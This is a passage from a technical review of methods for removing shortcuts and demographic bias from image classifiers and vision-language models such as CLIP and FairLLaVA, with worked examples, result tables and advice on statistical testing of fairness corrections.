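The effect was much larger in a harder test with four shortcuts. A ResNet-18 classified small pictures of cats and dogs, each with a coloured patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating that each matched the animal 95% of the time. Alavi tested all 16 combinations of shortcuts to remove. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when the newly removed shortcut had been helping and another still misled the model. Of the statistically significant changes in the groups' accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. Removing all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%.

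The theorem implies that a group should be safe once all the shortcuts that mislead it are gone, but such groups lost an average of 8.5 points. The network was poor at recognising the animals themselves, and the helpful shortcuts had been making up for that.

The theorem also assumes that an edit leaves the task feature intact. To test this, Alavi pasted a bird of the other class into some of the edited training pictures and kept the original label. When only the background cue had been removed, introducing this error into 5% of the pictures reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. In the formula, such errors lower $s_{\text{task}}$, so a remaining shortcut more easily outweighs it. A mask that covers part of the bird could do similar damage, as could removing an attention head that also carries information about occupations.

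In practice, edits are rarely this exact. On UrbanCars, Alavi's method raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1% when it selected from a ready-made library of exact edits, but only to 72.0% when other models generated the edits. When half of the simulated training examples had random values for the removed shortcut, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the shortcut kept some of its influence. A partial edit may therefore have fewer side effects because it removes less of the shortcut's influence.

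### Greater reliance on the shortcut that remains

Alavi's theorem assumes that the shortcuts are independent within each class. Hair length and clothing colour are not, since both depend partly on gender. In such cases, removing one cue can also make the model rely more on the other. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed this for linear models with more features than training examples. Such models can fit the data perfectly with infinitely many combinations of weights, and ordinary training tends to find the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

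In one of their examples, a task feature and two shortcuts all equal 1 in the only training example, and the correct score is 2. The three weights must add up to 2, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal:

$$\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$$

If an engineer removes one shortcut, the other two weights must sum to 2, so each becomes 1. The weight on the remaining shortcut grows by half, from 2/3 to 1, so that shortcut does more damage wherever it misleads the model.

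*MiMu* (2025) reports a similar pattern in transformers. A model trained on images with both a background shortcut and a watermark shortcut relied less on the background than a model trained on images with only the background shortcut.

Khani and Liang also showed that removing a shortcut can help one group and hurt another even when there is only one shortcut. Suppose the true score is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$ and the shortcut is $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = z_3 = 0$, so $y = 2$ and $s = 1$. Without the shortcut, the model predicts $2z_1$. With it, the smallest weights that fit the example give the prediction $z_1 + s$, which equals $2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$.

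| Test example | True score | With the shortcut | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $z_2 = 1$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only $z_3 = 1$ | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The training data contained no information about $z_2$ or $z_3$, so the model used the shortcut in their place, which was right for $z_2$ and wrong for $z_3$. Removing the shortcut increases the error from 0 to 2 for people who differ in $z_2$ and reduces it from 4 to 2 for people who differ in $z_3$. Khani and Liang proved that balancing the data, so that the shortcut and the label are unrelated, does not determine which of these effects will dominate, because that also depends on the other features.

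### Earrings, lipstick and toxic comments

Khani and Liang then trained small neural networks to tell from CelebA photographs whether a person was wearing lipstick. One version also received a label saying whether the person wore earrings. The networks had only 1,000 labelled photographs, and the results are averages over 50 runs:

| Group | Share of photographs | With the earring label | Without it |
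|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Accuracy fell for people when the earring shortcut gave the right answer for them, and rose for the others. The smallest group gained almost 26 points, but average accuracy fell by one point because the two groups that lost accuracy make up two-thirds of the photographs. One would expect this pattern when a model loses a helpful shortcut, even if it doesn't rely more on anything else.

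In a second comparison, Khani and Liang found that a model relied slightly more on the earring label when it did not also receive a hair-colour label. Giving each model whichever earring label was worse for each photograph reduced accuracy by 15.4 points with the hair label and by 16.8 points without it. When the earring labels were left unchanged, accuracy among people who wore only earrings was 37.0% with the hair label and 33.3% without it.

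Their results for toxic comments show that the accuracy gap between identity terms can narrow while accuracy for one term falls sharply. They removed 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", from the input of a text classifier. Among toxic comments, the largest difference in accuracy between terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points. But accuracy on toxic comments that mentioned "gay" dropped by 40 points, so the classifier missed far more abuse. On harmless comments with the same word, accuracy rose by 19 points. Some of the loss may not be real, because annotators had labelled comments such as "username is gay" as toxic.

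More data, labelled or unlabelled, can reduce these losses. In a test with handwritten digits, they shrank as the researchers added training data, which left fewer gaps in the data for the shortcut to fill. On CelebA, Khani and Liang used the model with the earring label to classify 50,000 unlabelled photographs, then trained a model without the label partly on those predictions. Average accuracy recovered to 83.2%, and accuracy for people who wore only earrings stayed at 58.7%. For people who wore both, accuracy was still about 10 points lower than with the earring label.

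### Gender bias in the rest of the caption

Bias can also move between parts of a model's output. Equalizer, the captioning model of Burns and colleagues, nearly halved the share of captions with the wrong gender. But its training losses apply only to gendered words, so a caption such as "a person in a suit and tie" can still reflect a stereotype.

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, designed a measure called LIC to detect this. They mask words such as "man" and "she" in the captions and train a classifier to guess the person's gender from what is left. They do the same with captions that people wrote for the same images. The difference in accuracy shows how much bias the captioning model has added:

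$$\text{amplification} = \text{accuracy on model captions} - \text{accuracy on human captions}$$

Comparing the two is necessary because human captions also contain clues. If the classifier guessed correctly for 60% of the human captions and 66% of the model's, for example, the model would have added 6 percentage points.

All the captioning models that Hirota and colleagues tested amplified gender bias, including models designed to reduce it, such as Equalizer. In their examples with photographs of men, Equalizer added words such as "suit" and "tie", which raised the bias score. One caption still leaned strongly toward men after the researchers hid both the man and his bicycle.

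This is compatible with Equalizer's lower error rate, because a model can identify a man correctly and still describe him with more male stereotypes than a person would. Equalizer's training may even encourage this, since a clearer choice between "man" and "woman" can influence the rest of the caption, but Hirota and colleagues did not isolate that cause. The score also counts accurate details, such as a tie the man is really wearing, although the comparison with human captions partly corrects for this.

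### Chest X-ray reports with smaller gaps

Some corrections have reduced several disparities at once. FairLLaVA, which Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, trained to write reports on chest X-rays, does not use attributions. During training, a small classifier learns to predict the patient's age, gender and race from the model's internal representations, while the model learns to make those predictions fail. The researchers compared it with LLaVA-Rad, a similar model without this penalty. The table shows the gap between the best and worst group in points, with LLaVA-Rad first and FairLLaVA second:

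| Measure of report quality | Race | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (matching words) | 6.22 → 1.61 | 3.61 → 0.59 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| BLEU-4 (matching phrases) | 6.20 → 0.61 | 3.39 → 1.01 | 0.23 → 0.45 |
| RadGraph-F1 (clinical content) | 6.20 → 3.50 | 19.97 → 5.60 | 2.23 → 0.47 |
| GREEN (clinical errors) | 8.02 → 9.97 | 16.91 → 12.29 | 2.29 → 1.80 |

Nine of the 12 gaps narrowed. Two gender gaps on the wording measures widened but stayed below half a point, while the racial gap on GREEN grew by almost 2 points. Overall quality fell slightly on all four measures, for instance from 35.8 to 34.3 on GREEN. The racial gaps are uncertain because each compares the best and worst of five groups, and the test set had only 51 images from Hispanic patients and 77 from Asian patients.

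FairLLaVA's penalty covered all three attributes, so these results don't show what happens to an untargeted attribute. Bhosale and colleagues also trained versions that targeted only one attribute, and they report that this typically lowers the equity-scaled scores for the other two. An equity-scaled score divides overall quality by one plus the gap. Compared with LLaVA-Rad, however, 19 of the 24 scores for untargeted attributes were higher. The five lower scores were all for gender, where the original gaps were so small that a slight increase lowers the score considerably.

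Groups in this dataset differ in several ways at once, so Bhosale and colleagues also ran a stricter analysis that compared age groups only among patients of the same race and gender, and did the same for the other attributes. The results were more mixed. The version that targeted only age widened the racial gap on both clinical measures, from 3.59 to 4.12 points on RadGraph-F1 and from 6.30 to 6.37 on GREEN. The version that targeted only gender narrowed the race and age gaps on both measures. Targeting all three attributes narrowed every gap on both measures, including the racial gap on GREEN, which had widened in the simpler comparison.

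Reducing bias on one attribute can also reduce it on another because attributes share cues. Bhosale and colleagues note that the age distribution in their data differs by gender and race, so a model that stops using signs of age may also lose a clue to gender and race. The attention head in CLIP that served both gender and age had a similar effect. Removing a shared cue helps if it misleads both groups, but if it was helping one of them, the rule in Alavi's theorem applies and that group may lose accuracy.

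### Three gaps in generated faces

An attribution-based study also reports a simultaneous improvement. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2025), in *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, worked with a network that generates faces. Their attribution graph links the channels of successive layers wherever a gradient indicates that one strongly affects the next. They look for channels whose attributions correlate with demographic statistics and change the generator's random input to check whether those channels really influence the faces. Training then shrinks the weights that feed them. On CelebA, they report these disparities:

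| Training | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias penalty | 0.141 | 0.163 | 0.098 |
| Bias penalty, channels chosen by correlation only | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Full method | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.041 |

All three disparities fell by more than half, but the penalty in the last two rows explicitly covers gender, race and age. It applies to any difference in demographic make-up between generated and real faces. About 60% of each improvement occurred in the second row, before the researchers added the full method. The table shows that training can reduce three targeted disparities together, and that much of the reduction doesn't require the complete attribution procedure.

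It is also unclear what the disparities measure. The printed formula subtracts one group's average generated output from another's. For a face generator, this would be the difference between, say, the average male face and the average female face, which should not be 0. CelebA's 40 labels don't include race, and the paper's main text doesn't explain how the researchers assigned it. Another table gives the full method's overall disparity on CelebA as 0.037, which is lower than all three values above, so it can't be their maximum or their average.

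Even with a clear measure, the result would apply to the faces a network generates, not to a VLM's decisions about people in photographs. Mohammad and Bayazıt could test for side effects by penalising only the gender disparity and then measuring the disparities in race and age.

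## Testing whether a correction worked

Several of the edits described so far looked more successful than they were because of how researchers tested them. Some researchers chose the edit on the test images, and others reported a gap without accuracy or checked only the attribute they wanted to correct. An engineer can avoid most of these errors with six steps:

1. Choose the edit, including its strength and thresholds, on images that are not in the final test. Otherwise, part of the improvement may be luck.
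2. Compare it with random edits of the same size and with a simple method that uses no attributions. Otherwise, the attribution may get credit for something that any disturbance would achieve, or that a cheaper method would do better.
3. Report every class, group and attribute, and combinations such as older women. An average can hide a disparity that has moved elsewhere.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for each gap. Small groups can show large gaps by chance.
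5. Report each group's own results and the model's performance on its ordinary task. A gap can close because the model got worse.
6. Repeat the test with other prompts, random seeds, datasets and models. A result may depend on the details of a single experiment.

### Separate images for choosing and testing

Large image classifiers need this separation even more than simple models do. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers without a language component. They point out that these classifiers can label their training images almost perfectly, so the gap between groups on those images is close to 0, however large it is on new images. For example, a classifier might correctly label 99.9% of its training images of both men and women, but 90% of new images of men and 80% of new images of women. A fairness penalty calculated on the training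 images would have almost nothing to correct.

Holding images back for testing can still leave enough to select attention heads. On Waterbirds, Yeo and colleagues found that fewer than 50 images were enough to identify the best heads in some sizes of CLIP.

### How many random edits to try

A random edit should change the same number of components as the selected edit, in the same layers and by the same amount. If the selected edit is no better than a random one, it has a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten random edits, but only a 1 in 51 chance of beating all 50. These odds hold only if the engineer chose the edit using images that are not in the test.

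Gains in accuracy need the same comparison. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed the heads of CLIP's image encoder one at a time and found that removing a single head could raise average retrieval recall by up to 1.2%. A small gain in accuracy, like the 0.42 points Yasser and colleagues got by removing four gender heads, is therefore weak evidence that the removed heads carried bias.

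### Combinations of groups

A model can treat men and women equally, and people with lighter and darker skin equally, but still treat combinations of gender and skin tone very differently. Suppose it recognises 80% of lighter-skinned male doctors and darker-skinned female doctors, but 60% of lighter-skinned female doctors and darker-skinned male doctors. If the four groups are the same size, it recognises 70% of doctors of each gender and each skin tone, so testing either attribute alone shows no gap. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* that earlier work on debiasing VLMs mostly tested one attribute at a time and could miss such differences.

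The report should also include results for attributes the edit didn't target. Gerych, Parent and colleagues warn that projecting one concept out of a VLM's embeddings can amplify shortcuts based on other concepts. Nobody can list every bias, so some of these increases will go unnoticed.

With 42 occupations each tested at the usual 5% threshold, about two would show a significant gap by chance even if the model were perfectly fair. Yasser and colleagues therefore used a statistical correction for multiple tests.

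### How many images a test needs

Let $p_m$ and $p_f$ be the shares of male and female doctors that a model recognises, and let $n_m$ and $n_f$ be the numbers of each in the test set. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is approximately

$$(p_m - p_f) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m} + \frac{p_f(1-p_f)}{n_f}}$$

With 20 doctors of each gender and recognition near 50%, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{20}+\frac{0.25}{20}} \approx 0.31$$

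or 31 percentage points. A model that treats men and women identically could easily show a gap of 20 points in such a test. The margin shrinks slowly as the groups grow:

| Doctors of each gender | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±31 points |
| 50 | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±14 points |
| 200 | ±10 points |
| 500 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±4 points |

Yasser and colleagues required at least 20 images per group for their statistical tests, so tests on the smallest groups could detect only very large gaps. Their data on doctors, with 180 men and 179 women, allow a more precise estimate. The gap was 23.8 ± 8.6 points before they removed the gender heads and 8.7 ± 9.8 points afterwards. The original gap was clearly real, but the remaining one could be anywhere from about −1 to 18 points.

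The effect of the edit is easier to measure than the remaining gap because both versions of the model labelled the same photographs, so only changed labels affect the comparison. Recognition of female doctors rose by 16 points, a net gain of 29 correct labels. If no woman lost a correct label, the margin of error on this improvement is about 5 points. It would be wider if some did, so an engineer should keep the results for each image, not just the totals.

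The formula fails for very small groups. If a model recognises all five older female doctors in a test set, the formula gives their recognition rate a margin of error of 0. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the test images, gives the same answer because every resample contains only correct results. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples. For the five doctors, an exact calculation puts the recognition rate between 48% and 100%.

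Combining attributes quickly makes groups small. Two genders, two skin tones and three age groups make 12 combinations, so 1,200 images of doctors spread evenly would leave 100 in each, and the gap between any two groups would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Real datasets are much less even. The version of FACET that Yasser and colleagues used has only 55 images of people labelled non-binary, with no more than ten in any occupation, so they had to leave this group out of the tests.

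With so few images, the conclusion can depend on where the burden of proof lies. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who assumes a model is fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who assumes the opposite. If a model is right about seven of ten people in a group, the optimist's upper limit for its true accuracy is

$$0.7 + 1.64\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10}} \approx 0.94$$

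When a group has too few test images, the results can't show whether the model is as accurate for that group as for another where it reaches 90%, or far worse. The result for that group is therefore "unknown", and resolving it requires more images.

### Levelling down

A gap can also close because the better-served group does worse, which is called levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The numbers in this table are invented:

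| Model | Cancers found, white patients | Cancers found, Black patients | Gap | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 10% |
| Levelling up | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 15% |
| Levelling down | 65% | 60% | 5 points | 8% |
| Worse for everyone | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 10% |
| Always "no cancer" | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% |

The three models in the middle have the same gap, but only one of them detects more cancers, so reporting only the gap would hide this difference.

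Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why fairness methods often produce this result. The methods typically look for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality condition. Both groups have predictions that the model is least sure about, and changing these reduces accuracy only slightly. Equalising the groups with the least loss of accuracy therefore means raising one and lowering the other. They saw this when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM AI Fairness 360. The disadvantaged group improved in these examples, but they object to losses for the other group that do not help the disadvantaged one.

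As an alternative, they propose a minimum rate for every group. If a model had to find at least 70% of cancers in each group, only the second model in the table would pass. This requirement also needs a limit on false positives, since a model that flagged everyone would find every cancer.

Zietlow and colleagues found a more extreme pattern in image classifiers. When they applied existing fairness methods to CelebA, every method reduced accuracy for both men and women, averaged over 13 facial attributes. The gaps narrowed because the better-served group lost more accuracy. The researchers recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-served group and collecting more data for it.

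Their own method generates extra training images for whichever group performs worst. With four groups, formed by crossing gender with the attribute to predict, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% and cut the equal opportunity gap from 22.0 to 12.3 points, but overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In another test, with only two groups and less data, worst-group accuracy rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%, while the equal opportunity gap widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so an engineer who looked only at the gap would have rejected that model.

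Comparing true and false positive rates within each group distinguishes levelling down from a collapse to one answer, like that of the *FAIR_XAI* classifiers that labelled everyone "not depressed". A levelled-down model still flags sick patients more often than healthy ones, while a collapsed model flags both at the same rate, either 0% or 100%.

In a generative model, the equivalent of a collapse may be an evasive answer. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) found that prompts asking text-only models to avoid bias improved scores largely because the models evaded questions. This is another reason to include questions with a clear answer.

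### One score for fairness and performance

In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) propose a protocol that checks bias and performance together. They fit each edit on one face dataset, either FairFace or UTKFace, then measure the skew in CLIP's retrieval results on held-out images from that dataset, on the other face dataset and on FACET. They also test how well the edited model classifies ImageNet photographs and matches images with captions.

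Their summary score, ABLE (Alignment and Bias Level Evaluation), is the harmonic mean of ImageNet accuracy and a fairness term:

$$\text{ABLE} = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{accuracy}} + \dfrac{1}{e^{-\text{MaxSkew}}}}$$

MaxSkew is the retrieval measure from the DeBiasLens tests, without the factor of 100. The fairness term is 1 when there is no skew. If the target is an even split, a term of 0.8 means that 62.5% of the retrieved faces have the same gender. ABLE is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either part is low. A model that answered at random might have no skew, but its ABLE would be close to 0 because it would classify only about one in 1,000 ImageNet photographs correctly.

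The table shows gender results for the CLIP model ViT-B/32, with edits fitted on FairFace. CLIP-clip deletes the embedding coordinates that carry the most information about gender. Calibrated projection, a 2023 method also called Biased-prompts or Ortho-Cali, edits only the text embeddings, making those of prompts such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" more similar. The joint method of Zhang and colleagues first aligns the gender information in images and text, then subtracts it from both.

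| Edit | FairFace skew | FACET skew | ImageNet accuracy | ABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.138 | 0.485 | 63.4% | 73.4 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.107 | 0.492 | 59.6% | 71.7 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.094 | 0.417 | 60.4% | 72.6 |
| Joint method | 0.090 | 0.466 | 62.5% | 74.2 |

All three edits reduced skew on FairFace, but two of them lost so much accuracy that they scored below unedited CLIP.

The ranking of the methods depends on the dataset used to fit the edits. Across four sizes of CLIP and two attributes, gender and age, the joint method had the highest ABLE in six of eight comparisons when fitted on FairFace, but had the highest outright in only two of eight when fitted on UTKFace. Fitting CLIP-clip on UTKFace raised ViT-B/32's gender skew on FairFace from 0.138 to 0.253.

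ABLE uses skew only from the dataset on which the edit was fitted, so a higher score doesn't show that the correction transfers to other datasets. In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026), the method raised ABLE for age from 67.0 to 77.4 in ViT-B/16 because skew on the source dataset fell from 0.421 to 0.151. Skew barely changed on the second face dataset (0.657 to 0.641) or on FACET (0.744 to 0.742). With the second dataset's skew, ABLE rises only from 58.9 to 60.2, and most of that increase comes from better ImageNet accuracy.

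ImageNet accuracy is also an incomplete check on performance. It mainly measures how well a model recognises objects and animals, so an edit could damage CLIP's ability to recognise occupations without lowering ABLE. The engineer should also measure accuracy on the task people will use the model for.

### Other prompts, seeds and images

Small changes to a test set can shift a bias score more than the correction being tested. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota (2025) altered details unrelated to gender in four standard test sets, including FACET. Hiding just 10% of the objects or slightly blurring the background shifted bias scores by up to 175% in generative VLMs and 43% in versions of CLIP. An engineer can make the same small changes to a test set, score the model on it before and after the correction, and see whether the improvement holds.

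Results also depend on the prompts. When Yeo and colleagues ran their full method on ViT-H/14 with three different sets of class descriptions, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds averaged 66.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Their main result for that model was 71.3%.

Testing several sizes of the same model may not be enough either. *Data Matters Most* (2025) compared versions of CLIP and identified the source of the training data as the main factor in both how biased a model is and how well debiasing works.

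### Head-to-head comparisons

Lian and colleagues compared eight methods for reducing bias in CLIP's classifications, including their own. The table shows results for ViT-L/14 on FACET occupations. The gaps are equal opportunity gaps between men and women, and F1 measures overall performance.

| Method | Average gap | Largest gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 49.8 | 70.8 |
| SFID | 9.3 | 49.8 | 69.2 |
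| FairerCLIP | 9.2 | 50.1 | 69.8 |
| PRISM | 8.1 | 48.3 | 69.0 |
| PRISM-mini | 8.6 | 49.2 | 69.2 |
| RoboShot | 8.5 | 47.3 | 69.3 |
| Ordinary projection | 9.0 | 50.2 | 68.6 |
| Calibrated projection | 9.2 | 50.4 | 69.3 |
| Lian and colleagues | 8.3 | 47.5 | 70.7 |

Four of the eight methods slightly increased the average gap, and the best method reduced the largest gap by only 2.5 points. Lian and colleagues' method preserved performance best. They argue that ordinary projection removes everything the prompts "male doctor" and "female doctor" contain, including part of "doctor", so their method targets only the difference between the prompts.

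The paper bootstraps each of these gaps and reports a spread of 0.1 to 0.5. If these were standard deviations in percentage points, a spread of 0.3 on the largest gap would require tens of thousands of people of each gender in one occupation, far more than FACET has. The paper calls them variances, which could correspond to much larger margins of error. The small differences between methods may therefore be noise.

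On the Flickr30K dataset, seven methods reduced gender skew in retrieval from 20.3 to between 11.7 and 14.3, but all of them also found the right image less often. An and colleagues' control experiment with random SAE features suggests that skew can fall simply because retrieval becomes more random.

None of the eight methods chooses its target by attributing CLIP's decisions about occupations. SFID comes closest, but it selects the coordinates that a separate gender classifier relies on.

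The most direct evidence on whether attribution helps comes from Yeo and colleagues, who also tested edits that use no attributions. This table sets those edits beside their head edits, again by the average accuracy gap between men and women in percentage points:

| Edit | Uses attributions | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.3 | 12.9 | 15.2 |
| Ablating selected heads | Yes | 10.9 | 10.7 | 12.4 |
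| Amplifying features in selected heads | Yes | 10.7 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| Both | Yes | 9.4 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| Amplifying features in the whole embedding | No | 14.3 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Calibrated projection | No | 10.2 | 9.2 | 9.4 |

Amplification worked better when applied to the selected heads than to the whole embedding, so choosing where to amplify helped. But calibrated projection, which needs no attributions, beat ablation in all three models and beat the full method in two of them. On Waterbirds, the full method did better than projection at every model size, and projection reduced worst-group accuracy in ViT-H/14 from 50.3% to 18.1%.

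Calibrated projection also shows that a result on one benchmark may not hold on another. In ViT-L/14, it narrowed the average gap from 12.9 to 9.2 points on the synthetic images that Yeo and colleagues used, but in the comparison by Lian and colleagues it widened the gap on FACET's real photographs from 8.9 to 9.2. The two papers may have used versions of ViT-L/14 trained on different data, which could explain part of the disagreement.

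Evidence from text-only models favours attribution, but only in comparison with random selection. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) compared neurons chosen by attribution in Llama-3.1 with 50 random selections. Intervening on the chosen neurons reduced stereotyping more in every domain, and language ability fell slightly only in the professions domain.

Choosing targets by attribution therefore often works better than choosing them at random, but nobody has shown that it consistently beats good methods that don't use attribution. No study yet seems to compare pixel masks, attention heads and SAE features against such methods on the same VLM, with separate test images and results for both accuracy and combined groups.
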